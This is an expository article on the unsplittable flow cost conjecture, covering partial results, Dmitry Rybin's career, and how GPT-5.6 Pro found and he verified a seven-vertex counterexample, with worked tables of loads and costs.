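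Later work relaxed the problem in other ways. Martens, Salazar and Skutella proved a version of the convex-combination form in which a shipment's size may vary between routings. As Traub and colleagues describe it, a shipment can be too large or too small by a factor of at most 2 in any one routing, but its average size over the combination is correct. If every routing delivered the original demands, the result would be the cost conjecture. Salazar and Skutella instead let each shipment use up to k paths. With two paths per shipment, a planner can stay within the budget and keep congestion within a factor of 2 of the minimum, again if no demand exceeds the smallest capacity.

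### Limits on how far a load may fall

The 1999 theorem limits how far loads rise when shipments become whole, but an arc's load may still drop to nothing. Morell and Skutella proved the mirror image of the theorem: in a network without directed cycles, every fractional flow has an unsplittable flow with

y(a) ≥ x(a) − D for every arc a.

No smaller allowance works for every network. Suppose ten shipments of size 1 are spread evenly over eleven parallel roads, so that each road carries 10/11. If each shipment must then take a single road, at least one road ends up empty, and its load falls by about 0.91D. Adding equal numbers of roads and shipments brings the drop as close to D as one likes.

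The proof again starts from any unsplittable flow and repairs it. If a shipment's path passes through v, and every arc on the path from s to v carries at least its fractional load, the planner can move the shipment to any other path from s to v, and none of the arcs it leaves falls more than D below its fractional load. Morell and Skutella show that such moves can bring any chosen arc up to its fractional load, and that no later move pushes the arc more than D below it, so the planner deals with the arcs one at a time. Majthoub Almoghrabi and colleagues note that the 1999 algorithm gives the same result if it shifts goods the opposite way around its cycles.

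Each of these theorems controls loads on one side only. Morell and Skutella conjectured that a single routing can do both, and stated two versions for networks without directed cycles:

*The two-sided conjecture:* every fractional flow has an unsplittable flow with x(a) − D ≤ y(a) ≤ x(a) + D for every arc a.

The *two-sided conjecture with costs* is that, for every fractional flow and all nonnegative unit costs, some such unsplittable flow costs no more than the fractional flow.

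The version with costs implies Goemans' conjecture, so Rybin's network disproved the version with costs too. A few weeks later, *Weighted Equitability and Matroid-Constrained Discrepancy* gave a counterexample to the version without costs. Morell and Skutella had proved both versions for demands that divide one another. At each stage of their proof, they write the current flow as a convex combination of flows whose loads are rounded up or down to neighbouring multiples, so the errors telescope in both directions. For arbitrary demands without costs, they proved the weaker bounds x(a)/2 − D ≤ y(a) ≤ 2x(a) + D.

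Lars Rohwedder pointed out to Morell and Skutella that the lower bounds matter for a scheduling problem. Jobs arrive over time, each can run only on certain machines, and the aim is to minimise the longest time between any job's arrival and its completion. In the corresponding network, each machine is a chain of vertices, one for each arrival in order, and job j is a terminal with an arc from the j-th vertex of each machine that can run it. The load on the arc into a machine's j-th vertex is the total length of job j and all later jobs that are assigned to that machine. The work that arrives for the machine during an interval is therefore the difference between two loads on its chain. Limiting this difference requires an upper bound on the larger load and a lower bound on the smaller one.

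Under the two-sided conjecture, the difference would exceed its fractional value by at most twice the length of the longest job. Every schedule needs at least the length of the longest job to finish it, so an efficient algorithm for the conjecture would have given a schedule within a factor of 3 of the best. Bansal and Kulkarni had proved a factor for this problem that grows with the logarithm of the number of jobs.

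### Series-parallel networks

Another way to approach the conjecture was to restrict the network and allow any demands. A series-parallel digraph has a start vertex and an end vertex, and is either a single arc or a combination of two smaller series-parallel digraphs. They may stand in series, with the end of one joined to the start of the other, or in parallel, with a common start and a common end. Majthoub Almoghrabi and colleagues proved that in such a network every fractional flow is a convex combination of unsplittable flows with

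x(a) − D < y(a) < x(a) + D for every arc a.

This result implies both the cost conjecture and Morell and Skutella's stronger conjecture for these networks. The result holds even when each shipment has its own source.

The proof first rearranges the goods without changing the load on any arc. Goods that cross a component from its start to its end are interchangeable, so the planner can choose whose goods go through which branch. In the paper's running example, eight shipments of sizes 1, 2, 1, 1, 1, 2, 1 and 1 travel from the start to the end over three parallel branches with loads 6.5, 2 and 1.5. If the shipments are laid end to end in a line and each branch takes the next stretch, the first branch gets the first five shipments and a quarter of the sixth. The second gets the rest of the sixth and half of the seventh, and the third gets what remains.

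A branch then shares at most two shipments with other branches, one at each end of its stretch. If the branch divides again, the planner cuts its stretch in the same way, and each smaller branch still carries parts of at most two divided shipments. Such a flow is called *almost unsplittable*.

Finally, the planner sends each divided shipment whole through one of the branches that share it. This changes a branch's load by less than D at each end of its stretch, and so by less than 2D in total. A suitable convex combination of these choices restores the original loads on average. Lowering the bound from 2D to D takes a more delicate argument, because the planner must avoid adding load at both ends of the same stretch. All the flows in the combination can still be computed efficiently.

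### Planar networks

A network is planar if one can draw it on a flat sheet without arcs crossing. For planar networks without directed cycles, Traub and colleagues proved two results that come close to the conjectures. They showed that there is always an unsplittable flow whose loads all lie within D of the fractional loads. When the unsplittable flow must also cost no more than the fractional flow, they proved a bound of 2D. The article appeared in a journal on 22 July 2026, the same day as Rybin's counterexample.

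In a planar network, the planner can choose planned paths that avoid the kind of trap in the example with ten terminals. Traub and colleagues divide the fractional flow into paths that never cross in the drawing and number them in the order they leave the source. The numbers for different terminals then cannot interleave. Suppose paths 1 and 3 lead to t₁ while paths 2 and 4 lead to t₂. Paths 1 and 3 together enclose a region. Paths 2 and 4 start on opposite sides of its boundary but both end at t₂, so one of them would have to cross the boundary.

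This order turns the choice of paths into a discrepancy problem, in which one makes many yes-or-no choices while trying to keep a family of running totals close to their fractional values. The non-interleaving order makes the problem tractable. Each time the algorithm solves it, the number of paths per terminal falls, until every terminal has only one.

The theorem with costs gave a bound of 2D for planar networks, whereas Goemans had conjectured D. No one had proved a bound with costs of any fixed multiple of D for general networks.

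### From a two-sided load bound to a cost bound

In October 2025 Swamy and colleagues proved that the two conjectures of Morell and Skutella are nearly equivalent. If the two-sided conjecture without costs were true, then for every fractional flow in a network without directed cycles there would be an unsplittable flow that costs no more and whose load on each arc is within 2D of the fractional load. The short proof extends a technique Linhares and Swamy developed for spanning trees.

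Suppose some method turns any fractional flow into an unsplittable one with all loads within D, but pays no attention to costs. Given a fractional flow x, the planner takes two steps:

1. Among all fractional flows whose loads lie within D of x on every arc, find a cheapest one, y. This is a linear program.
2. Delete the arcs that y does not use, and apply the method to y. Call the resulting unsplittable flow z.

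The loads of z are within D of those of y, which are within D of those of x, so the loads of z are within 2D of those of x. Less obviously, z costs no more than x, even though the method that produced z did not use costs.

To see why, move a small distance from y in the direction away from z, to the point y + ε(y − z). Since z uses only arcs on which y has some load, no load becomes negative if ε is small enough, so this point is still a fractional flow. Its loads differ from those of x by at most D + εD. Now take the weighted average of this flow and x, with weights 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε). The average is the fractional flow

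w = y + (ε/(1 + ε)) · (x − z),

and its loads differ from those of x by at most (D + εD)/(1 + ε) = D. So w was one of the candidates in the first step. Since y was a cheapest candidate, w cannot cost less than y. But the cost of w is the cost of y plus ε/(1 + ε) times the difference between the costs of x and z. That difference is therefore at least zero, and z costs no more than x.

The 1999 theorem cannot replace the two-sided conjecture in this argument, because the argument needs a bound on how far loads can fall. When the planner moves away from z, the load rises on every arc where z has less than y. If z could fall far below y on some arc, the load of w there might exceed that of x by more than D, and w would not be a candidate.

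The premise has been proved for planar networks without directed cycles, so the reduction gives another proof of the 2D cost bound for those networks. The reduction also applies beyond single-source problems. For shipments around a ring, each sent either clockwise or anticlockwise, Swamy and colleagues use it to turn an existing guarantee of 1.3D without costs into one of 2.6D with costs. The premise was disproved for general networks in August 2026, so the implication is still true but can't be used to prove a cost bound there.

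### Whether specialists expected it to be true

No survey of expert opinion exists, but most of the published evidence suggests that specialists leaned towards believing the conjecture. Martens, Salazar and Skutella tested their algorithm on a computer and reported in the abstract of *Convex combinations of single source unsplittable flows* that the preliminary results support the strong version, with the original demands. Such tests can only show that the instances tried were not counterexamples. In 2022 Morell and Skutella conjectured a stronger statement, which suggests that they did not doubt the weaker one. Traub and colleagues called their theorem for planar networks "a further positive sign" for all three conjectures.

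Other remarks were more guarded. Skutella's paper treats it as an open problem whether the bounds without costs carry over to flows with costs, although it also reports that Goemans thought they did. Swamy and colleagues wrote that it was "wide open" whether the conjecture held even with a larger constant multiple of D, and added "if true" when they described the two-sided conjecture as the more ambitious one to prove. Like Traub and colleagues before them, they said that a proof with any constant multiple of D would be a breakthrough, and neither of these two groups' papers discusses how to look for a counterexample.

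## Dmitry Rybin's work before July 2026

Dmitry Rybin, who published the counterexample, had just finished a doctorate on using machine learning to search for combinatorial objects. He had not worked on the partial proofs, and none of the papers on his homepage is about network flows, but he had known about the cost conjecture since he was an undergraduate.

### Nizhny Tagil, Moscow and the olympiads

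Rybin grew up in Nizhny Tagil, an industrial city in the Urals, and spent his last school years at the lyceum of Ural Federal University. He told HSE University in an interview after the disproof, *AI Enables Researchers to Tackle More Complex and Important Problems*, that he scored the maximum 300 points across three of Russia's national school-leaving exams.

Rybin says he learned at 16 that Russia had a national mathematics olympiad. In April 2016 he finished in its top five or top six, according to different parts of his homepage. That June he attended the training camp for Russia's team at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the world contest for school pupils. His homepage doesn't list a place on the team. In early 2017 he won a silver medal at the International Zhautykov Olympiad, a school contest in Kazakhstan.

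Rybin won his main prize in 2019 at the International Mathematics Competition for University Students (IMC) in Bulgaria, as a third-year student at HSE University in Moscow. According to HSE University, 360 students from 77 teams took part. The closing slides of the IMC (2019) list him among the five winners of the Grand First Prize, the highest individual award. HSE's team came third with 283.67 points, 0.16 behind the University of Bonn. Rybin's homepage describes his win as winning the "International Math Olympiad" at university level, but the IMC is separate from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).

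Rybin chose HSE's mathematics faculty on the advice of friends and studied there from 2017 to 2021. He did research in representation theory, combinatorics and mathematical physics under Boris Feigin and Valery Gritsenko. He remembers arriving at 11 a.m. for lectures and staying until Dmitry Kaledin's seminars ended at midnight. In 2021 he published his first preprint, on a family of polytopes (the higher-dimensional counterparts of polygons) that arise in representation theory.

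### A doctorate on searching with machine learning

In 2021 Rybin moved to Shenzhen, on the border with Hong Kong, for a doctorate at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Zhi-Quan (Tom) Luo supervised him. He received the degree in the summer of 2026, about a month before the HSE interview. Rybin told HSE that the hardest part was getting used to how long research takes, because his strength is concentrating intensely on one problem for a short time.

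The thesis is on machine-learning-based search methods for combinatorial optimisation, the task of finding the best of finitely many arrangements when there are far too many to try one by one. A search method determines which arrangements to try, and machine learning can improve those choices using the results of earlier attempts. Looking for a counterexample is similar, since one must find an object with a certain property in a huge collection, and checking a small candidate is much easier than finding it.

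Some of his other work from these years also involves choosing among many combinations. csauthors.net's *Dmitry Rybin* lists a 2022 paper on a linear-time algorithm for intelligent reflecting surfaces, which are panels of small elements that redirect a radio signal. Each element has only a few possible settings, and the problem is to choose the best combination. On his homepage, he also mentions work on the design of South Korea's 5G network.

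dblp's *Dmitry Rybin* records one article that he wrote alone, *When greedy gives optimal: A unified approach*, published in the journal *Discrete Optimization* in 2024. A greedy algorithm takes the choice that looks best at each step and never goes back on it. A standard example is paying an amount with as few coins as possible by always taking the largest coin that fits. With coins of 1, 3 and 4, this pays 6 as 4 + 1 + 1, although 3 + 3 uses one coin fewer. As Suzuki and Miyashiro (2021) explain in *Characterization of canonical systems with six types of coins*, the general problem is NP-hard, yet the greedy method is optimal for almost all real currencies. *The change-making problem for six coin values and beyond* (2023) cites Rybin's article alongside other work on coins and on the related Knapsack problem.

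If each coin is a whole multiple of the next smaller one, the greedy method always works, because any group of small coins that adds up to a larger coin can be exchanged for it. Skutella proved the cost conjecture for unsplittable flow when the demands, which are the sizes of the shipments, satisfy the same condition.

### A faster way to multiply a matrix by its transpose

The best-known result from the doctorate is the algorithm RXTX, which Rybin published with Yushun Zhang and Luo in *XXᵀ Can Be Faster* (Rybin, Zhang and Luo, 2025). RXTX computes the product XXᵀ of a matrix X and its transpose Xᵀ, whose columns are the rows of X. Each entry of XXᵀ is the sum of the products of matching entries in two rows of X. Numerical software libraries include a standard routine for computing XXᵀ.

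The algorithm builds on Volker Strassen's 1969 discovery of a way to multiply two 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of the usual eight. His formulas also work when the entries are themselves matrices, so one can cut large matrices into blocks, apply the formulas to the blocks, and compute each smaller product the same way. Halving the side length of the matrices then divides the number of multiplications by 7.

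The product XXᵀ should take less work than a general product because it is symmetric. If X consists of four blocks, with A and B in the top row and C and D in the bottom row, then XXᵀ has the blocks

AAᵀ + BBᵀ, ACᵀ + BDᵀ and CCᵀ + DDᵀ,

and its fourth block is the transpose of the second. Four of these six products again multiply a matrix by its own transpose, so the same method can compute them. The other two are general products, for which Strassen's method is available.

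Let q be the cost of XXᵀ as a fraction of the cost of a general product of the same size, for large matrices. Each block product is a seventh as expensive as its full-size counterpart, so

q = (4q + 2)/7, which gives q = 2/3.

This was the best earlier figure. RXTX divides X into sixteen blocks instead of four and needs 34 block products, eight of which multiply a matrix by its own transpose. The side of each block is a quarter of the original, so the costs are divided by 49:

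q = (8q + 26)/49, which gives q = 26/41, or about 0.634.

This is 4.9% below 2/3, which the paper rounds to a 5% saving. The paper reports the same saving when additions are counted too, and a 9% shorter running time in a test. The improvement is a constant factor, so the number of operations still grows at the same rate with the size of the matrix.

Rybin writes on his homepage that he saved 10% of operations for XXᵀ and causal attention, a step in language models that involves triangular matrices. He does not explain there where the figure comes from. The paper's general figure for XXᵀ is 5%. The saving is about 10% for a 4×4 matrix of ordinary numbers, where RXTX needs 34 multiplications and the older method needs 38.

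### How the search found RXTX

Rybin and colleagues combined reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, with mixed-integer linear programs, which are linear programs where some unknowns must be whole numbers. A matrix with rows (x₁, x₂) and (x₃, x₄) shows the idea. The search must produce three expressions:

x₁² + x₂², x₁x₃ + x₂x₄ and x₃² + x₄².

The learned part of the program proposes a long list of candidate products, each one sum of entries multiplied by another. A first integer program then looks for ways to build the required expressions by adding and subtracting candidates. The same expression can be built in several ways; for example, x₁x₃ + x₂x₄ also equals x₁(x₃ + x₄) + (x₂ − x₁)x₄. A second integer program chooses the smallest set of products that can build all the expressions. A product that looks wasteful for one expression can be worth including if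 others can reuse it. The program then changes part of the candidate list and repeats the process.

The learned part only has to propose useful components, and the exact solver combines them. Anyone can check the resulting algorithm by expanding its formulas, without knowing how the search found it.

Other researchers soon continued this work with a different kind of search. *Faster Algorithms for Structured Matrix Multiplication via Flip Graph Search* (2025) describes random walks that move only between correct algorithms. It covers fifteen combinations of matrix types. For products with a transpose, its algorithms compute a larger share of the block products by calling themselves. These recursive products take fewer operations than general ones. If ten of the 34 products in RXTX were recursive instead of eight, q would fall from 26/41 to 24/39, or about 0.615.

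### A theorem proved with o3 and GPT-5

In September 2025 Rybin described a different way of working with AI in a blog post, *Using GPT-5 to prove new theorems on matrix multiplication* (Rybin, 2025). He prompted OpenAI's general-purpose language models in ordinary prose and formulas to try to find the smallest number of multiplications needed to compute a product of several matrices.

Strassen's algorithm multiplies two 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications, so using it twice computes the product ABC of three such matrices with 14, whether one starts with AB or BC. But an algorithm could also compute some expressions from each order and combine them. It was not obvious that every such mixture needs at least 14 multiplications.

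Rybin limited the question to algorithms that do not divide, do not add terms involving different matrices (such as a₁b₂ + a₃, where only the first term contains an entry of B), and do not rely on ab being equal to ba. The last condition ensures that the algorithms still work when the entries are themselves matrices.

When he asked OpenAI's model o3 for the minimum directly, its answer was wrong about which algorithms were allowed and gave no meaningful proof. Discussing that class of algorithms with o3 was more useful, because one of its answers contained the main idea, which was to replace C with the identity matrix. Multiplying by the identity leaves a matrix unchanged, so the algorithm for ABC must then compute AB, which takes at least seven multiplications.

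A bound of 14 follows from this by splitting the multiplications into two groups. Those in the first group join A to B or to an expression in B and C. Those in the second join C to B or to an expression in A and B. When C is the identity, every multiplication in the second group has a fixed number as one factor. Such multiplications do not count, so the first group must contain at least seven. Similarly, setting A to the identity shows that the second group must contain at least seven. No multiplication belongs to both groups, so there are at least 14.

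Rybin then asked GPT-5 to prove the general formula. If C(n, n) is the smallest number of multiplications for two n×n matrices, then the smallest number for k of them is

(k − 1) · C(n, n).

GPT-5's proof first shows that every multiplication can be assumed to join two neighbouring stretches of the chain A₁, …, Aₖ. It then picks a place r where two matrices meet and replaces every matrix except Aᵣ and Aᵣ₊₁ with the identity. Only the multiplications that join the chain at that place still have variables on both sides. Together they must compute AᵣAᵣ₊₁, so there are at least C(n, n) of them. There are k − 1 such places, which gives the formula as a lower bound. Multiplying the matrices one after another achieves this number, so it is the minimum.

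The theorem applies only under Rybin's three conditions. He thinks the first two probably hold for the best algorithms, but this is not known. He leaves open whether an algorithm that uses ab = ba could do better.

The models contributed the main steps of the proof, but Rybin had already chosen the class of algorithms, and his prompt to GPT-5 contained the exact formula to prove. The cost conjecture was also a precise statement, but he did not know whether to look for a proof or a counterexample.

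Rybin told HSE that he and Chinese friends are building a "$100 million start-up" in Shenzhen to find algorithms with AI. He did not say whether the figure refers to money raised, a valuation or a goal.

### Earlier attempts on the cost conjecture

Rybin came across the cost conjecture in 2020, in his fourth year at HSE. He says he "immediately wanted either to prove it or disprove it". He returned to it occasionally over the following years, first alone and later with OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, but did not settle it.

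The earlier failures are only weak evidence about what o1 and o3 could do, because Rybin did not say in the interview how long they worked or what he asked them, including whether he wanted a proof or a counterexample. His experience with o3 on matrices shows how much the form of a question could matter. In July 2026 he asked GPT-5.6 Pro for a counterexample to the conjecture, and the model found one after five hours of reasoning.

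## July 2026: four prompts and five hours of search

Rybin published his conversation with GPT-5.6 Pro along with the network. In each of the conversation's four rounds, he sent a short message and the model reasoned at length before answering. Ge and colleagues report that it reasoned for about 53, 89, 94 and 88 minutes, a total of about 5 hours and 24 minutes.

In his first message, Rybin wrote, "Construct a counterexample to general (non-planar) case of Dinitz Garg Goemans conjecture." He then added, "You should do a breakthrough and find a structured counterexample." The word "non-planar" pointed the model away from networks that can be drawn without crossing arcs, for which Traub and colleagues had already come close to proving the conjecture.

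After the first answer, Rybin wrote, "Please continue research and find a complete unconditional counterexample." An unconditional counterexample does not depend on any unproved assumption. In his third message, he told the model to continue and to "Have a clear strategy obtained from deeper understanding of the problem structure." He began the fourth with "It's enough of partial results" and again asked for a complete, unconditional counterexample.

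The messages total 58 words, according to PCWPlus' *A ChatGPT megcáfolhatott egy közel 30 éves matematikai sejtést*, a Hungarian news report. Only the third gives advice on method, and that advice would suit almost any problem in mathematics. Zucker reports in *You Should Do a Breakthrough* that Rybin told the model nothing else.

In the first round, the model searched for a counterexample and reported that it had not found one. Media reports, repeated by HSE University in its interview with Rybin, incorrectly say that the model refused the task at first.

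### Round one: gadgets and an exact test

The model began by designing *gadgets*, small pieces of network that each enforce one conflict, such as preventing two particular shipments from both taking their cheap routes. Gadgets are standard in proofs that a problem is hard, because one can design them separately and then join them together. Here, enough conflicts might force whole shipments onto expensive routes more often than the fractional flow uses them.

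To judge a candidate, the model used the version of the conjecture without costs. It fixed a network, the demands and a fractional flow with loads x(a), and checked whether x is a convex combination of admissible unsplittable flows. One can carry out such a test in four steps:

1. List every path from the source to each terminal.
2. Form every unsplittable flow by choosing one path per terminal.
3. Discard the flows that put more than x(a) + D on some arc a.
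4. Use a linear program to look for nonnegative weights, summing to one, with which the remaining flows average to x.

In a network without directed cycles, the candidate is a counterexample exactly when no such weights exist. This test does not require guessing any costs during the search, because linear programming duality supplies them afterwards.

The model reported that it had tested 7,248 small layered instances, where arcs lead only from one layer of vertices to the next, and 378 larger random networks without directed cycles. None was a counterexample. Each test is exact but covers only one choice of demands and one fractional flow, so the same network could still give a counterexample with different numbers.

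### How a hybrid path destroys a counterexample

The main difficulty came when the model joined its gadgets into one network. Where planned routes shared arcs, a shipment could start along one route and finish along another. Once the model included these hybrid paths, the apparent counterexamples failed.

A network with two terminals shows how this happens. Terminals t₁ and t₂ each have demand 1. The designer plans two routes for t₁, a direct arc s→t₁ that costs 1 and a free route s→p→q→r→t₁, and two free routes for t₂, s→p→t₂ and s→q→r→t₂. The fractional flow sends 0.8 units to t₁ over the direct arc and 0.2 along the free route, and splits t₂'s demand evenly between its two routes, for a total cost of 0.8. The arcs s→p and q→r each carry 0.7 units, so an admissible unsplittable flow may put at most 1.7 on either of them.

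The planned free route to t₁ uses both of these arcs, and each route to t₂ uses one of them. If the shipment to t₁ takes the free route, it shares an arc with the other shipment, and the load there rises to 2, which is too much. If only the planned routes are used, the shipment to t₁ must therefore take the direct arc. That costs 1, more than the fractional flow, so the network looks like a counterexample.

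But the shipment to t₁ can also go from s straight to q, as goods for t₂ do, and then finish along its own planned route. This path doesn't use s→p, so that arc is free for the other shipment.

| Path to t₁ | Path to t₂ | Load on s→p | Load on q→r | Cost | Admissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s→p→q→r→t₁ | s→p→t₂ | 2 | 1 | 0 | no |
| s→p→q→r→t₁ | s→q→r→t₂ | 1 | 2 | 0 | no |
| s→t₁ | s→p→t₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
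| s→t₁ | s→q→r→t₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| s→q→r→t₁ (hybrid) | s→p→t₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |

The designer cannot reserve s→q for goods going to t₂, because any shipment can use any arc. Charging for s→q does not help either. If it costs c per unit, the fractional flow, which sends half a unit over it, costs 0.8 + 0.5c. The planner can still choose either the hybrid path, which costs c, or the direct arc, which costs 1, and the cheaper of the two never costs more than the fractional flow.

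### Rounds two and three: partial results

Similar failures continued through the second and third rounds, and the model began to draw general conclusions from them. It established that no instance with equal demands can be a counterexample. The two demands in the example above are equal, so some admissible routing had to cost no more than the fractional flow, however the designer arranged the arcs.

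This restriction was not new to specialists, but it did tell the model to vary the sizes of the shipments.

The model also explained why one of its constructions, which was anchored on two terminals, had failed. Ge and colleagues do not reproduce the explanation, but a proof of their own covers a simple case with two terminals. Suppose that each terminal has a free route and a paid one, and that the only inadmissible choice is to send both shipments along their free routes. Let the demands be d₁ ≥ d₂, so that D = d₁, and let α₁ and α₂ be the shares of the two demands that the fractional flow sends along the free routes. If the two shipments together overload an arc that both free routes share, then

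d₁ + d₂ > α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + d₁.

Subtracting d₁ from both sides gives d₂ > α₁d₁ + α₂d₂. The right side is at least (α₁ + α₂)d₂, so α₁ + α₂ < 1.

The planner can therefore choose a routing at random without ever sending both shipments on their free routes. With probability α₁ only the first shipment takes its free route, with probability α₂ only the second does, and otherwise both take their paid routes. The average of these three routings is the fractional flow, so at least one of them costs no more than the fractional flow. This argument can fail with three terminals, because three shares can add up to more than one even when any two add up to less.

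By the end of the third round, the model's results suggested that a counterexample would need several unequal demands and a conflict involving the whole network. The model had not proved this, and after almost four hours of reasoning it still had no counterexample.

### Round four: the finished network

The fourth answer contained the complete instance, a certificate for the gap in cost, a program that enumerates the routings, and LaTeX source for a write-up. The network has seven vertices and nine arcs. Each of its three terminals has one zero-cost route and one route with positive cost. The zero-cost routes share limited space on the backbone, the chain of arcs from s through u and v to w.

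Hybrid paths cannot arise in this network. In the failed example, goods could reach q from either s or p, which allowed a shipment to switch from one planned route to another. In the final network, only one arc enters each of u, v and w, so two routes that separate can meet again only at a terminal, where both end. Each terminal has two incoming arcs and therefore exactly two paths from the source. Ramos and colleagues confirmed this in Isabelle by classifying every path from the source to a terminal.

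Rybin had asked for a counterexample in the non-planar case, but the network he received is planar. One can draw it without crossings by placing s, v and w at the corners of a triangle and u in the middle. The sides of the triangle are the arc v→w and the routes that join s to v through t₁ and s to w through t₂. The arcs s→u and u→v and the route that joins u to w through t₃ run inside it. The instance therefore also disproves the conjecture in the planar case, which the prompt had set aside.

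With the graph fixed and the largest demand scaled to 1, an instance is determined by its costs and five other numbers, namely two demands and the three shares that go along the free routes. The model gave t₁ and t₃ the same demand and the same share, which reduced the five numbers to three. It then stated three inequalities that are enough to make such an instance a counterexample. Ge and colleagues later proved that the inequalities are also necessary for instances with this symmetry. Finally, the model put costs only on the three paid routes and chose them so that sending a whole shipment by its paid route costs the same for every terminal.

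### What the transcript does not explain

The transcript does not show how the model chose the final graph. Ge and colleagues suggest that repeated failures narrowed the possibilities until this graph was one of a few plausible candidates. That is possible, but the visible results give it only limited support. The result on equal demands holds for every network, so it could not have favoured one graph over another. The trouble with hybrid paths was a good reason to look for a graph whose routes do not meet again before their terminals, but no published step leads from there to a chain of three shared arcs.

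The choice of costs is also unexplained. It is not obvious that one can ignore positive costs on other arcs, but Ge and colleagues later proved it. If any nonnegative unit costs produce a counterexample on this graph, then so do some costs that are positive only on the arcs used by a single paid route. It is unclear whether the model had an argument for this or just tried the simplest arrangement. The transcript also doesn't show how rigorously the model derived the three inequalities. None of this affects the disproof, because anyone can check the instance without knowing where it came from.

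Ge and colleagues place the search between blind enumeration and construction guided by theory. They judge that the model stayed close to enumeration when looking for a graph, trying thousands of candidates and learning a few lessons from the failures. When looking for the numbers, it used algebra to reduce the problem to three unknowns. This judgement fits the public record, but it is less certain for the graph search because the record is missing the step that produced the graph.

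They were most impressed by how quickly the model switched from one way of working to the other. They think a human researcher could have taken each step, but would have found it much harder to keep up such a broad search through so many failures.

### What Rybin contributed

Rybin told HSE University that his role was to choose the problem, persist and verify the solution. He called the conversation "rather absurd" because he had kept insisting that the model make a breakthrough until it did.

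Zucker argues that the messages required no meaningful knowledge from Rybin's doctorate, although his background probably helped him know that this problem was worth asking about. The wording of the messages supports this, since none of them corrects a mistake or proposes a graph, a range of demands or a method of proof. In his earlier work on matrix products, by contrast, Rybin chose the class of algorithms and gave GPT-5 the exact formula to prove.

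A person need not even choose the problem. Zucker writes that Matty Hempstead, a computer science graduate in Australia, gave the same model a link to a list of conjectures in graph theory, told it to pick an open one and find a counterexample, and took a nap. The model disproved a conjecture that had been open for about 22 years and that Hempstead had never heard of. Rybin chose his problem more deliberately. He had tried the cost conjecture himself, and specialists had been publishing partial proofs of it for more than two decades.

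Rybin also chose which answer to look for. His first message to GPT-5.6 Pro asked only for a counterexample, although most of the published evidence suggested that the conjecture was true. Without that instruction, the model might have spent hours trying to prove a false conjecture. The choice required no new mathematics, but it may have mattered more than anything else in the 58 words.

It is harder to say how much Rybin's persistence contributed. The model stopped three times without a counterexample, and each time he sent it back to work. If he had accepted the third answer, he would have had only some restrictions on what a counterexample could look like, which were hardly publishable. But his later messages gave the model no new information about the problem, so a program that automatically replied "continue" might have done as well. That same month, OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol, another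 model in the series, to prove the cycle double cover conjecture, which was more than 50 years old. According to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, the company also told the model not to give up. Neither case includes a run without encouragement, so its effect is unknown.

Verifying the counterexample took far less work than finding it. Each of the three terminals has two paths, so there are only eight unsplittable flows to check. Rybin did not have to follow five hours of reasoning or trust the model's count of failed candidates.

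## The seven-vertex counterexample and how it was checked

Rybin's network has a source s, three intermediate vertices u, v and w, and three terminals t₁, t₂ and t₃. The demands are 15, 10 and 15, so the maximum demand D is 15. Three of the nine arcs form the path s→u→v→w, and the other six lead into the terminals, two into each.

Every terminal has a paid route and a free route, and the fractional flow splits each shipment between them. Ge and colleagues give these routes and amounts:

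| Terminal | Demand | Paid route | Amount | Free route | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t₁ | 15 | s→t₁ | 10 | s→u→v→t₁ | 5 |
| t₂ | 10 | s→t₂ | 6 | s→u→v→w→t₂ | 4 |
| t₃ | 15 | s→u→t₃ | 10 | s→u→v→w→t₃ | 5 |

The load on an arc is the sum of the amounts on all the routes that use it. For example, all three free routes use u→v, so its load is 5 + 4 + 5 = 14. Both routes to t₃ begin with s→u, so this arc carries all 15 units for t₃, plus the 5 and 4 units on the free routes to t₁ and t₂, for a load of 24. In the next table, the limit is the most that an admissible unsplittable flow may put on the arc, which is the fractional load plus D.

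| Arc | Fractional load | Limit | Unit cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| s→u | 24 | 39 | 0 |
| u→v | 14 | 29 | 0 |
| v→w | 9 | 24 | 0 |
| s→t₁ | 10 | 25 | 2 |
| v→t₁ | 5 | 20 | 0 |
| s→t₂ | 6 | 21 | 3 |
| w→t₂ | 4 | 19 | 0 |
| u→t₃ | 10 | 25 | 2 |
| w→t₃ | 5 | 20 | 0 |

Only three arcs cost anything, one on each paid route. The fractional flow therefore costs

2·10 + 3·6 + 2·10 = 58.

Sending a whole shipment along its paid route always costs 30, since 2·15, 3·10 and 2·15 all equal 30. An unsplittable flow therefore costs 0, 30, 60 or 90, depending on how many of the three shipments take their paid routes. To cost no more than 58, it must send at least two shipments at no cost. The fractional flow sends two thirds of one shipment, three fifths of another and two thirds of the last along their paid routes. These shares add up to 29/15, so it costs 30 · 29/15 = 58.

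### The eight unsplittable flows

Each terminal has exactly two paths from the source, because two arcs enter it and only one arc enters each of u, v and w. With three terminals, this gives 2³ = 8 unsplittable flows.

The arcs into the terminals never decide whether one of these flows is admissible. Each carries goods for one terminal only, so its load is at most 15, and the lowest limit on any of them is 19. Only the three backbone arcs need checking:

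| Shipments sent free | Load on s→u (limit 39) | Load on u→v (limit 29) | Load on v→w (limit 24) | Cost | Admissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 15 | 0 | 0 | 90 | yes |
| t₁ | 30 | 15 | 0 | 60 | yes |
| t₂ | 25 | 10 | 10 | 60 | yes |
| t₃ | 15 | 15 | 15 | 60 | yes |
| t₁ and t₂ | 40 | 25 | 10 | 30 | no, s→u is over by 1 |
| t₁ and t₃ | 30 | 30 | 15 | 30 | no, u→v is over by 1 |
| t₂ and t₃ | 25 | 25 | 25 | 30 | no, v→w is over by 1 |
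| all three | 40 | 40 | 25 | 0 | no, all three arcs are over |

Each pair of free shipments overloads a different backbone arc, so an admissible unsplittable flow can send at most one shipment for free. The other two cost 30 each, so the total is at least 60. This is more than 58, which disproves the cost conjecture.

The pair t₁ and t₂ is the least obvious, because their shipments total only 25 units and the limit on s→u is 39. But the shipment to t₃ also crosses s→u whichever route it takes, bringing the load to 40. The route to t₃ that has a cost starts with s→u, the backbone's first arc, and avoids the rest of the backbone.

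Each pair exceeds its limit by only one unit. If the allowance were 16 instead of 15, all three pairs would be admissible and the cheapest admissible flow would cost 30. The cost gap is also small, since 60 is only about 3.4% more than 58. But any gap disproves a universal statement, and this one can't be a rounding error because all the numbers are integers.

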